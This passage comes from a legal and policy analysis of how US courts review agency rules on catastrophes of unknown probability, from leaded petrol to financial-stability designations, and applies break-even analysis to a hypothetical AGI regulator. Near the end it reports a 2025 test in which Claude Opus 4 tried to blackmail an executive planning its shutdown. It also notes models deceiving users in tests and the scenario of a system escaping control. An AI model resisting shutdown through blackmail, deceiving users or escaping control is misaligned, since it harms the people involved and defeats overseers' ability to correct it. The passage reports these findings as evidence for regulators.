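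The D.C. Circuit has been more forgiving. In September 2024 it returned the Good Neighbor Plan's record to EPA so the agency could answer the comments more fully, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. EPA issued its answer in December, using only information it had when it made the rule. It wrote that "it would not matter if there were one state or 50 states", according to Reilly's *EPA seeks to buttress smog control plan defense* (2024). Industry groups challenged this answer too, in Kinder Morgan's *Joint Petition for Review* (2025). In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit also rejected claims that the new soot standard was arbitrary, according to ELR's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

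The D.C. Circuit never ruled on EPA's new explanation of the ozone plan. Harvard EELP's *Air Transport Rules*, a timeline of the dispute, records that EPA extended the suspension to every covered state in November 2024. A new administration announced in March 2025 that it would roll the plan back, and the court put the case on hold the next month. *Ohio*, like *Michigan*, is one of the decisions listed in the presidential memorandum of April 2025.

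Courts have since also overturned some of EPA's rejections of state plans. Barrett had pointed out that no court had yet done so. Later in 2024 the Sixth Circuit held in *Ky. Energy and Env't Cabinet v. EPA* (2024) that EPA had acted arbitrarily in rejecting Kentucky's plan. According to E&E News' *Federal court U-turns on Texas smog plan ruling*, the Fifth Circuit ruled for Texas in March 2026, reversing its own decision from a year earlier partly because EPA had changed its approach. The Fifth Circuit upheld the rejection of Louisiana's plan on procedural grounds.

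In January 2026 EPA proposed to approve the plans of eight states, including Kentucky and Alabama. EPA said in its *Proposed Approval of State Plans to Address Cross-State Transport of Ozone-Forming Air* (2026) that it would act on the remaining states separately. Power plants must still meet limits designed for the weaker 2008 ozone standard, according to EPA's *Interstate Transport for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS*. The Supreme Court suspended the Good Neighbor Plan only until the courts could decide whether it was lawful. More than two years later, the courts have not ruled, and EPA is dismantling the plan.

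## Can an agency act on a catastrophe whose probability nobody can state?

In the ozone dispute, EPA could calculate what it cost to remove a ton of nitrogen oxides. Nobody can make that kind of calculation for some dangers, because the harm lies in the future or has too many causes to separate. Courts have often let agencies act on such dangers anyway, including leaded petrol, greenhouse gases and the risk of another financial crisis. But in 2016 a judge overturned the government's finding that one large insurer's distress could threaten the American financial system.

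### Leaded petrol

Fuel companies had added lead to petrol since 1923 to raise its octane rating. By the early 1970s about 90 percent of American petrol contained it. Companies added 200,000 tons of lead each year, and cars released most of it into the environment. Lead in large doses causes anaemia, paralysis and death. But everyone also took in lead from food, and some city children swallowed flakes of old lead paint. Lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source, so scientists could not isolate the harm from petrol.

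The Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 EPA found that leaded petrol presented "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children, and ordered refiners to cut the average lead content to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. It reasoned that lead from exhaust settles near busy roads and gets into household dust, and that young children swallow the dust from their hands and absorb some of the lead. One study in Newark had found lead poisoning and overexposure twice as common among children living close to major roads. But EPA could not say precisely how much lead children absorbed this way, and conceded that scientists had not settled whether exposure too low to cause symptoms did any damage.

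Refiners and makers of lead additives sued, arguing that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside in 1974, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

Judge Wright, writing for the majority, pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it. A law against danger therefore lets an agency act before anyone is hurt. He also wrote that harm need not be probable, because danger depends on both probability and severity. The public can be endangered by "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as by a greater risk of a lesser one.

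Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose one hazard has a one-in-ten chance of killing 100 people, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 100,000:

- 0.1 × 100 = 10 expected deaths
- 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 expected deaths

If harm had to be probable before an agency could act, the agency could not regulate either hazard. Wright did not make this calculation, but he wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided".

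He relied on *Reserve Mining* (1975), a case decided by the Eighth Circuit, a Midwestern appeals court. A company was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to several towns. Asbestos workers had unusually high rates of stomach and bowel cancer, and some doctors suspected that swallowing the fibres was one cause, but nobody had shown that drinking them hurt anyone. The court called the theory "acceptable but unproved" and the probability of harm low, but held that the waste endangered health. Because the risk was somewhat remote, the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering an immediate halt.

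The D.C. Circuit also said EPA could draw conclusions from trends, preliminary data, suspected but unconfirmed links and "theoretical projections from imperfect data". EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", and it had to consider all the available information and give rational reasons.

The Ethyl Corporation objected that people know from experience what plagues and storms do, but nobody had seen the disaster EPA feared. Wright answered in a footnote that a lack of past disasters is "inherent in such a threat" and does not show that the danger is unreal. Congress had wanted to protect the public before such a disaster happened.

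For an agency facing an unprecedented catastrophe, this is the most useful passage in the case, but another footnote limits it. Wright wrote that the trade-off between probability and severity "must be confined to reasonable limits", and cited a 1975 decision about the worst class of nuclear reactor accident. In that decision, the same court accepted that such an accident was so unlikely that the Atomic Energy Commission needed to give it only minimal attention in an environmental study. The limit is less strict than it may look, because the court did not stop an agency from acting on a remote catastrophe it took seriously. The commission itself thought the accident extremely unlikely, and the court let it do less.

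Two judges in the majority disagreed about how courts should review scientific evidence. Chief Judge Bazelon thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to review it and wanted courts to concentrate on whether the agency's procedures were open and fair. Judge Leventhal replied that judges must learn as much of the science as they need to decide the legal questions. Wright sided with Leventhal in his opinion and went through the lead studies at length, so the agency could act on uncertain science, but the court would still examine its evidence closely.

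*Ethyl* rested partly on deference to EPA's reading of the statute, which courts no longer give after *Loper Bright*. The change probably matters little, because Wright also called EPA's interpretation "the correct one". In 1977 Congress rewrote the provision to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public, and used the same phrase elsewhere in the Clean Air Act.

### A margin of safety

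EPA's next rule on lead was an air-quality standard, which limited the concentration of lead in outdoor air and had to include "an adequate margin of safety". That phrase governs how strict a limit must be, whereas "endanger" governs whether an agency may regulate at all.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (1980), the judges reviewed a limit that EPA had derived in four steps:

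- EPA took 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as the highest safe level for a child.
- To keep 99.5 percent of children below 30, it calculated that the average child should have no more than 15.
- It estimated that food, paint and other sources apart from air accounted for 12 of those 15, which left 3 for air.
- It estimated that each microgram of lead in a cubic metre of air adds about 2 micrograms per decilitre to a child's blood. The limit was therefore 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

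EPA had started from subtle changes in children's blood chemistry, but the lead industry argued that the agency could guard only against effects known to be clearly harmful. The court disagreed, reasoning that a margin of safety is meant to protect people from effects scientists have not yet confirmed, so it would be pointless if EPA had to confirm them first. According to ELR's case summary, *Lead Indus. Ass'n v. EPA* (1980), the court held that Congress had left both the threshold for "adverse health effects" and the size of the margin to EPA's discretion. It also held that EPA did not have to consider cost, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Whitman* 21 years later.

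The decision came out on 27 June 1980, five days before the Benzene decision. Unlike OSHA, EPA had a statute that called for a margin of safety, and it had worked through a calculation that its opponents could check.

### Greenhouse gases

After the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, EPA had to decide whether emissions from new cars contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare." In 2009 it found that they do. Industry groups and several states objected that EPA had not said how much warming or what concentration of gases would be dangerous, or how likely the harm was.

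In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. E.P.A.* (2012), the D.C. Circuit held that EPA did not need to set a minimum threshold of risk or harm. The court applied the reasoning of *Ethyl*, under which the required probability falls as the harm gets worse, and no single figure suits every case. Some remaining uncertainty did not invalidate EPA's finding.

The judges still required evidence from EPA. They described a substantial record, with many specific and often quantitative findings about how the gases affect the climate and how climate change affects people. EPA could therefore say a good deal about probability, even though it did not have to name the point at which the risk became unacceptable. The decision would be less help to an agency with little evidence. EPA has since repealed the endangerment finding.

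### Preventing the next financial crisis

Financial collapse is a closer analogy to a catastrophe of unknown probability. Crises are rare, each one differs from the last, and regulators can't run experiments. After the 2007–2008 crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to make another crisis less likely.

One dispute concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil or an interest rate. Since 2003 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had exempted mutual funds and similar investment companies from most of its rules on trading derivatives. In 2012 it narrowed the exemption, requiring a fund to register and file reports if its trading, excluding genuine hedging against losses, exceeded certain limits, one of which was 5 percent of its portfolio's value. The CFTC said that there was no reliable source of information on how these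 funds used derivatives, and that the reports would help regulators notice dangers to the whole financial system.

The statute required the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to "consider the costs and benefits" of its rules in light of factors such as protecting the public and sound risk management. Two business associations complained that the agency had not quantified the benefit of preventing future crises. In *Investment Co. Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Judge Sentelle (2013) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". When Congress wants a rigorous quantitative analysis, he wrote, it says so in the statute. A reasoned discussion in words was enough under the CFTC's statute.

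The associations also objected that the CFTC lacked market data. Sentelle called this a "catch-22", because they were using the lack of data to attack a rule meant to collect it. He also accepted the 5 percent limit. An agency may not "pluck a number out of thin air", but where it has to draw a line, a sensible judgment is enough. The CFTC had explained that a large enough fund could be a major participant in the market even at 5 percent.

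Two years earlier, the same court had struck down the SEC's rule on board elections in *Business Roundtable*, partly because the SEC had not properly considered whether existing regulation met the need. The CFTC, by contrast, had examined what the SEC already required, explained what was missing, and proposed to align its own rules with the SEC's.

The rule in *Investment Company Institute* was fairly mild, since funds above the limit had to register and report but could keep trading. Sentelle did not say his reasoning depended on this, but judges might be less willing to accept an unmeasured benefit as justification for a ban.

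### The insurer that might fail

Dodd-Frank also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of federal regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The council must consider ten factors listed by Congress, including the company's debts, its links with other large firms and how far other agencies already regulate it, along with any other "risk-related factors" the council thinks appropriate. The list includes neither the probability that the company will fail nor the cost of supervising it.

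In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, the country's largest life insurer. The council assumed MetLife was already in severe distress and asked how that would affect everyone else. MetLife sued, and Judge Collyer cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Fin. Stability Oversight Council* (2016).

She objected that the council had said in its 2012 guidance that it would consider a company's vulnerability to distress, but had not done so for MetLife. An agency may change its approach if it explains why, but the council insisted that it had changed nothing. She also found that the council had departed from its own definition of a threat to financial stability, which required damage severe enough to hurt the wider economy. She did not hold that Dodd-Frank requires an estimate of probability. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2016) notes that the court called the process "fatally flawed",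 although it agreed that MetLife was the kind of company the council could designate.

Collyer also held that the council had acted unreasonably under *Michigan v. EPA*, decided the year before, because it had expressly refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards that MetLife would have to meet, so the government could argue that the costs were unknowable. Sentelle had accepted a similar argument when he excused the CFTC from counting the costs of requirements it had not finished writing. But the council had assumed that the unwritten standards would bring benefits, so it could not consistently leave out their costs.

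The council's method had a reasonable purpose. Few regulators predicted which firms would fail in 2008, and a law against financial collapse would do little good if they had to make such predictions. The words "could pose a threat" also direct attention to what would follow from distress, not to how likely distress is. But a method that ignores likelihood cannot distinguish a reckless company from a careful one of the same size. Suppose the failure of either of two insurers would cost the economy $500 billion, and that one has a 1-in-100 chance of failing each year and the other a 1-in-10,000 chance:

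- $500 billion × 0.01 = $5 billion in expected harm per year
- $500 billion × 0.0001 = $50 million in expected harm per year

The council would have treated the two alike. It could have avoided this without exact odds by comparing MetLife's debts and cash reserves with those of insurers that had failed, and saying whether MetLife looked more or less fragile.

### Why the CFTC won and the council lost

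Both agencies wanted to prevent a financial crisis, and neither could state the probability of one. The CFTC had considered costs and benefits, as its statute required, while the council had considered only benefits. The CFTC's opponents complained only that it had not quantified one benefit. The CFTC was also reversing its 2003 policy, but it said so and explained that funds now traded far more derivatives and that Congress had changed the law after the crisis. Sentelle held that the CFTC did not have to prove the new policy better than the old one. The council could probably have defended its new approach in the same way if it had admitted the change.

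The consequences also differed. The CFTC wrote a registration and reporting rule for every fund above a limit, while the council singled out one company for supervision that could include new requirements on its capital, debts and plans for an orderly failure.

*MetLife* is weaker authority than *Investment Company Institute*, because a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. The government appealed, but the two sides agreed to drop the case under a new administration, and the appeals court dismissed it in January 2018 without ruling on Collyer's reasoning.

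### The council reverses itself

Since losing to MetLife, the council has changed its position on both likelihood and cost each time it has revised its guidance:

| Guidance | Consider how likely the company is to fail? | Compare costs with benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Yes, as Collyer read it | No |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | No | No |
| 2026 (proposed) | Yes | Yes |

In the 2019 version, the council accepted Collyer's criticisms and went further. It said it would first try to deal with risky activities across the whole market, and would designate a single company only if that failed. FSOC (2023) replaced this guidance under the next president. The council dropped the priority for activities and both analyses the 2019 version had required, reasoning that Dodd-Frank does not require them.

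In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose a return to its earlier approach. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the council would again compare costs with benefits before designating a company, and would count the likelihood of distress when estimating the benefits. It would also, for the first time, consider "impediments to economic growth" when identifying risks to financial stability. Debevoise, another law firm, says in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The comment period closed in May. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists votes on the budget and the minutes at the council's September meeting but none on the guidance, so the change was apparently still pending then.

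No court has ruled on whether the 2023 approach is lawful. A company designated under it could no longer argue that the council had broken a promise to assess likelihood, because the council openly withdrew that promise. The company could still argue, as MetLife did, that *Michigan* requires the council to consider cost. But nobody has had occasion to sue. The council designated only four companies in its early years, and the last left its supervision in 2018. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet in the five years under review because the council had not selected any company, even though the committee's charter requires quarterly meetings.

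An AGI authority could face the same difficulty. If it promised in its own guidance to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before restricting a model, a court could hold it to that promise even if Congress had never required an estimate.

### The Supreme Court on scientific predictions

*Baltimore Gas* (1983), the nuclear-waste decision on deference to scientific predictions, gives agencies the strongest general support. But the Court stressed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had openly discussed the uncertainties and used its assumption for a limited purpose.

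The justices repeated the principle in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit held that the board should have studied more fully the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that when an agency makes speculative assessments or predictive or scientific judgments, a court must be "at its most deferential".

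Kavanaugh presented this as a settled rule of administrative law, so agencies can fairly cite it in other fields. But the case arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not prohibit those effects. The dispute was over how much the board had to put in a report, not over a restriction on a company. The Court also left *Ohio v. EPA* in place, so although courts defer to an agency's predictions, the agency may still lose if it ignores a serious objection to one.

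Both cases also involved agencies allowing something to go ahead, so the same deference would help an agency that predicted little danger and lifted a restriction.

### What separates the winners from the losers

The amount of proof an agency needs depends first on the words Congress chose:

| Statutory words | Case | What the agency had to show about probability |
|---|---|---|
| "will endanger" | *Ethyl* | A significant risk, which can be smaller if the harm is greater |
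| "adequate margin of safety" | *Lead Industries* | No proof that every effect it guards against is harmful |
| "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | *Coalition for Responsible Regulation* | No minimum level of risk |
| "consider the costs and benefits" | *Investment Company Institute* | No number for the chance of preventing a crisis |
| "could pose a threat" | *MetLife* | The company's vulnerability, because the council's guidance said so |
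| "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe" workplaces | Benzene | That a significant risk more likely than not exists |

An agency can act most easily without knowing the odds when its statute uses words about future harm, such as "endanger" and "anticipated". The council lost because it would not discuss cost and denied changing its policy when the judge could see that it had. Its statute's wording does not explain the loss, since "could pose a threat" is at least as permissive as "will endanger". The agencies that won admitted what they did not know and explained why they were acting anyway. EPA also restricted leaded petrol gradually, which Wright counted in its favour.

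The winning agencies could also point to harm that had already happened in some form. Doctors had treated children for lead poisoning, scientists had measured a warming climate, and the CFTC wrote its rule a few years after a financial crisis. Even in *Reserve Mining*, where the theory was weakest, scientists already knew that inhaling asbestos causes cancer. Wright's footnote supports acting before the first disaster, but none of these courts had to decide whether an agency may restrict an activity to prevent a kind of harm that nobody has yet seen on any scale.

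## How could an agency justify a rule without knowing the odds?

An agency that can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still calculate how high that probability would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost. Economists call this break-even analysis. The agency then only has to argue that the probability is above that threshold, which is easier than giving an exact figure.

### The break-even point

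On average, a rule pays for itself if it costs no more each year than the loss it prevents. The loss it prevents is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, times the damage if it happens, times the share of the risk that the rule removes. The lowest yearly probability that justifies the rule is therefore:

- yearly cost of the rule ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose an AGI authority's limits cost $20 billion a year, mainly by delaying useful products, and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. To compare deaths with dollars, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small dangers. If each of a million people would pay $13 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. On that value:

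- for one million deaths, $20 billion ÷ (1 million × $13 million × 0.1) = about 1.5 percent a year
- for 100 million deaths, $20 billion ÷ (100 million × $13 million × 0.1) = about 0.015 percent a year

Agencies set their own values. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million, which would lower the two results to about 1.4 and 0.014 percent. The other assumptions matter far more:

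| Deaths in the catastrophe | Rule removes 1% of the risk | Rule removes 10% | Rule removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15% a year | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 million | 0.15% | 0.015% | 0.003% |
| 8 billion | 0.002% | 0.0002% | 0.00004% |

The $20 billion should include every harm the rule causes, such as deaths from diseases that a delayed AI system would have helped cure. The share of risk removed could also be zero or negative if the limits drove the work to less careful developers abroad.

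### Border documents and car bombs

The Department of Homeland Security uses break-even analysis because large terrorist attacks are too rare for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It used this method, for example, for a proposed rule on the documents people must show to enter the United States by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* called the available data and methods "inadequate" for estimating the benefits of such rules.

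In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis*, Willis and LaTourrette (2008) calculated what share of the expected yearly loss from terrorism the rule had to prevent to justify its cost. Using a commercial risk model's estimate of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion in losses, they found that the share was 7 to 13 percent. If the true loss was half as large, the rule had to prevent twice that share. Officials could then see how much of the loss the document checks had to prevent, but not whether the checks would prevent that much.

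The same method can count against a programme. John Mueller and Mark Stewart, writing in Slate, applied it to American spending on homeland security. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, they calculated that the increase in spending since 2001 would be justified only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010. But if each attack were a thousand times as costly, stopping two a year would be enough to justify the spending.

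Critics of break-even analysis argue that, for any catastrophe, the assumed size of the loss largely determines the result. If an AGI authority assumed that everyone on Earth would die, its $20 billion rule would break even at odds of about one in 520,000 a year. Nobody could show that the true odds are lower, so almost any restriction would pass. An authority should therefore publish results for several sizes of loss, with its evidence that each could happen.

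Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, two law professors, raise a more basic objection in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016). They argue that an agency that has calculated a break-even point must still decide whether the real probability is higher. If it has some idea of the probability, it should state a number, and if it has none, the calculation doesn't help it decide. They want agencies to publish their best estimate, however rough, and revise it as evidence arrives. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, is more favourable to break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He argues that an agency can often set upper or lower bounds on a benefit even when it can't estimate the benefit itself.

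Masur and Posner are right that an agency can't avoid a judgment about probability, but the judgment can be quite rough when the break-even point is far from any plausible estimate. An official who believes only that the annual chance of a catastrophe is between 0.1 and 5 percent knows enough to accept a rule that breaks even at 0.015 percent, but would need better evidence for one that breaks even at 1.5 percent.

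### Asking experts

An agency can get a rough probability through structured expert elicitation, which means questioning specialists under fixed rules. The agency defines the event precisely, chooses experts with differing views, and asks each for a best guess and a range. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges were narrow enough to be useful and contained the right answer about as often as they should have.

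American agencies have used expert panels for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used them for its 1990 study of severe reactor accidents, and EPA consulted twelve experts for a 2006 study of deaths from soot. Justice Powell's opinion in the Benzene case also supports the practice.

The method works best when the test questions resemble the real one. An engineer who predicts valve failures well will probably give useful estimates about a related reactor fault. It is much less clear that someone who correctly predicts next year's AI test scores can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

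### Planning for the worst

An agency could also ignore probabilities and choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Sunstein defends a limited version in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that when a potential harm is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, it may make sense to eliminate the worst case, as long as doing so doesn't cost too much or create equally serious dangers.

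Cass Sunstein rejects stronger forms of the precautionary principle, under which an activity must stop until someone proves it safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he points out that regulation carries risks too. Blocking nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and delaying a drug may leave patients to die. A principle that forbids anything not proven safe would therefore forbid both the activity and the regulation, and gives no guidance on choosing between them.

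The same problem limits maximin for AGI. At worst, allowing a training run might produce a system that escapes control, while forbidding it might let a less careful developer build the same system first. If both outcomes would cause the same number of deaths, maximin gives no reason to prefer either choice, and the authority has to ask which outcome is more likely. The maximin argument is stronger for cheap measures that create no comparable danger, such as protecting a model from theft.

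Federal rules from the 1970s required agencies that lacked important information for an environmental study to include a worst-case analysis. In 1986 the White House's environmental council replaced this rule with one that required agencies to consider low-probability catastrophes only if the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on "pure conjecture". The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989).

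### Waiting to learn

An irreversible decision loses the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value." Suppose a new AI system would bring $50 billion in benefits if it is safe, but has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, which would mean no benefits and $200 billion in damage. Waiting a year would reduce the benefits of a safe system to $45 billion.

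| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × $50 billion − 0.1 × $200 billion | $25 billion |
| Test for a year, release only if safe | 0.9 × $45 billion | $40.5 billion |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, release | 0.9 × $45 billion − 0.1 × $200 billion | $20.5 billion |

A year of reliable testing is worth $15.5 billion here, while a year of waiting without learning anything loses $4.5 billion. The one-in-ten chance of danger need not be exact, because with these figures testing beats immediate release whenever that chance is above about 2.4 percent.

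Option value can also favour delaying a rule. If the rule would make companies build expensive facilities they couldn't use for anything else, and the danger is still some years away, the regulator may do better to wait until it knows what protection works. Some information comes only from use, so a ban on release could prevent the learning that was meant to justify the ban. A limited release with reporting duties would preserve more of that information, as the railroad and derivatives regulators tried to do with their reporting requirements.

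In 2023 the White House's draft guidance on cost-benefit analysis recommended this kind of analysis in some situations, especially where effects are irreversible, such as the loss of an endangered species. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, welcomed the idea but thought the draft applied it too narrowly.

### White House review

An agency has to persuade the White House before it defends a rule in court. The basic requirements for this review are in *Regulatory Planning and Review*, an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1993 and later presidents have amended. The order covers any rule that may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or that raises new legal or policy issues. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the draft, and the agency normally can't publish it until the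 review is over.

Unless a statute requires another approach, the agency must choose the option with the greatest net benefits and determine that the benefits "justify" the costs. The order doesn't require the agency to quantify every effect. It accepts that some are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider", so a break-even analysis with a written explanation could satisfy it.

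Since February 2025, the order has also covered independent agencies, whose rules earlier presidents had mostly left out of this review. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (White House, 2025) explains how they must comply. Congress therefore could not rely on an AGI authority's independence to keep its rules out of OIRA review, though it could exempt them by statute.

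The detailed method is in Circular A-4, a guidance document from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA. The 2003 version recommends break-even (or "threshold") analysis for effects that an agency can't quantify. It also calls for a formal analysis of probabilities when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year. OMB warned agencies in 2004 that it might return rules whose analysis fell short.

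The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes some of the main changes. Agencies could give more weight to costs and benefits for poorer people, and the new version recommended counting worldwide effects in some cases. It also set the standard discount rate at 2 percent a year. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the 2003 version had used both 3 and 7 percent, and that the new rate fell gradually to 1.1 percent for the distant future. A $1 trillion loss 50 years from now counts as $372 billion today at 2 percent and $34 billion at 7 percent. The choice of rate would matter much less for a danger expected within a few years.

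Outsiders had asked for other changes while the revision was in draft. In its comments, the Institute for Law & AI asked that the revision require agencies to consider long-run effects, partly because large rules could affect catastrophic and existential risks. The economist Kenkel objected that the draft departed from standard practice in several ways, including how it treated benefits without a money value.

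The new version lasted little more than a year. In January 2025 President Trump's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 text, which remains the guidance as of December 2026. The order also directs agencies to name at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs. A rule costing $20 billion a year would be very hard to offset. But the order exempts rules on national security and homeland security, and an AGI authority could reasonably argue that its limits qualify.

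Sidley's *OMB’s Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes an October 2025 memorandum in which OIRA made review easier for agencies that want to remove rules, with the aim of speeding up repeals. An administration could therefore probably get through White House review faster when relaxing AGI limits than when imposing them.

Companies and campaigners can't enforce any of these requirements directly. The 1993 order says it is meant only to improve the government's internal management and creates no right "enforceable at law or equity". If OIRA approved a rule with a poor cost-benefit analysis, a company could not ask a court to overturn the rule for violating the order or Circular A-4.

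The analysis still becomes part of the record, and a challenger can attack it as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, argue that courts increasingly expect a rule to do more good than harm. They cite a 2023 Fifth Circuit decision against a rule requiring GPS trackers on fishing boats, and a Texas trial judge's 2026 decision against a rule that tripled the cost of notifying the government about mergers. Both authors worked at OIRA and favour the trend. Some courts resist it, as the D.C. Circuit did three months later in the soot case.

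### What could the record on AI contain?

An AGI authority writing a rule in late 2026 would have plenty of evidence that advanced AI can be dangerous, but no direct measurement of how likely a catastrophe is.

Incident reports show that a kind of failure or misuse has happened. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Such reports are weak evidence of how often incidents happen, because companies find only some of them and publish only some of those they find.

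The absence of a catastrophe so far also does not show that the risk is small. If the yearly chance had stayed the same since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, four years without a catastrophe would rule out only a yearly chance above about 53 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the chance is below 1.5 percent would take nearly 200 such years. The chance has surely not stayed the same, since the systems have changed so much, and that makes the past four years even less informative.

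Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do or tends to do, provide better evidence about particular steps towards a disaster. They can show that a model is able to find security flaws, or that it sometimes deceives its users in a test, but not how often those test conditions occur in real life. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email and told them that an executive planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and said it knew of no such case in actual use. If an agency presented the 96 percent as a measure of everyday danger, its opponents could easily discredit it in court.

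AI developers' own statements could make it awkward for them to challenge a rule. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. If one of those companies argued in court that the danger was speculative, a judge might reasonably ask why its head had signed the statement. However, the statement gave no probability, and executives may have commercial reasons to make their products sound powerful.

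Some of these statements are also narrower than they look. When Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that they were needed to keep the model from helping with weapons of mass destruction. That statement supports taking a precaution, but it isn't a finding that the model was dangerous.

Only expert surveys offer a probability of the catastrophe itself, and respondents' answers vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. One group gave a median estimate of 5 percent, and a mean of about 16 percent, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group of respondents gave a median of 10 percent for the same outcome resulting specifically from a failure to control AI, even though the narrower event can't be more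 likely than the broader one. Whether the wording influenced the answers or the two groups happened to differ, the figures are too unstable to treat as measurements.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which participants debated for months and estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median AI expert said 12 percent, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, said about 2 percent. The debate did little to bring the two groups closer. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, so an agency could not present them as current opinion.

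The forecasts are still useful for showing how an agency might combine a survey with a break-even analysis. The agency can convert them into yearly chances by spreading them evenly over the 78 years to 2100. It can then compare those chances with the break-even point of the same $20 billion rule, again assuming the rule removes a tenth of the risk. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, including about 34 million Americans if the deaths fell evenly across the world's population.

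| | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| AI experts' forecast | 0.16% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 0.03% |
| Break-even point, counting deaths worldwide | 0.002% |
| Break-even point, counting American deaths only | 0.045% |

If the authority counts deaths worldwide, the rule is worth its cost on either forecast, but if it counts only American deaths, the rule is worth its cost on the experts' forecast and not on the superforecasters'. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, directs agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and to report foreign effects separately.

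Both comparisons depend on the assumption that the rule removes a tenth of the risk, which neither survey covered. The authority would need separate evidence for that, such as tests of how often the required safeguards stop a model from doing something dangerous.

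## How have courts reviewed a government judgment that an AI system is a risk?

In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's judgment that relying on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was risky. Officials had not estimated the probability of any harm. In August a trial judge in California found the judgment baseless. A month later, the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for a closely related one. The courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about what the evidence showed and how far to trust the officials' predictions.

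### The contract dispute

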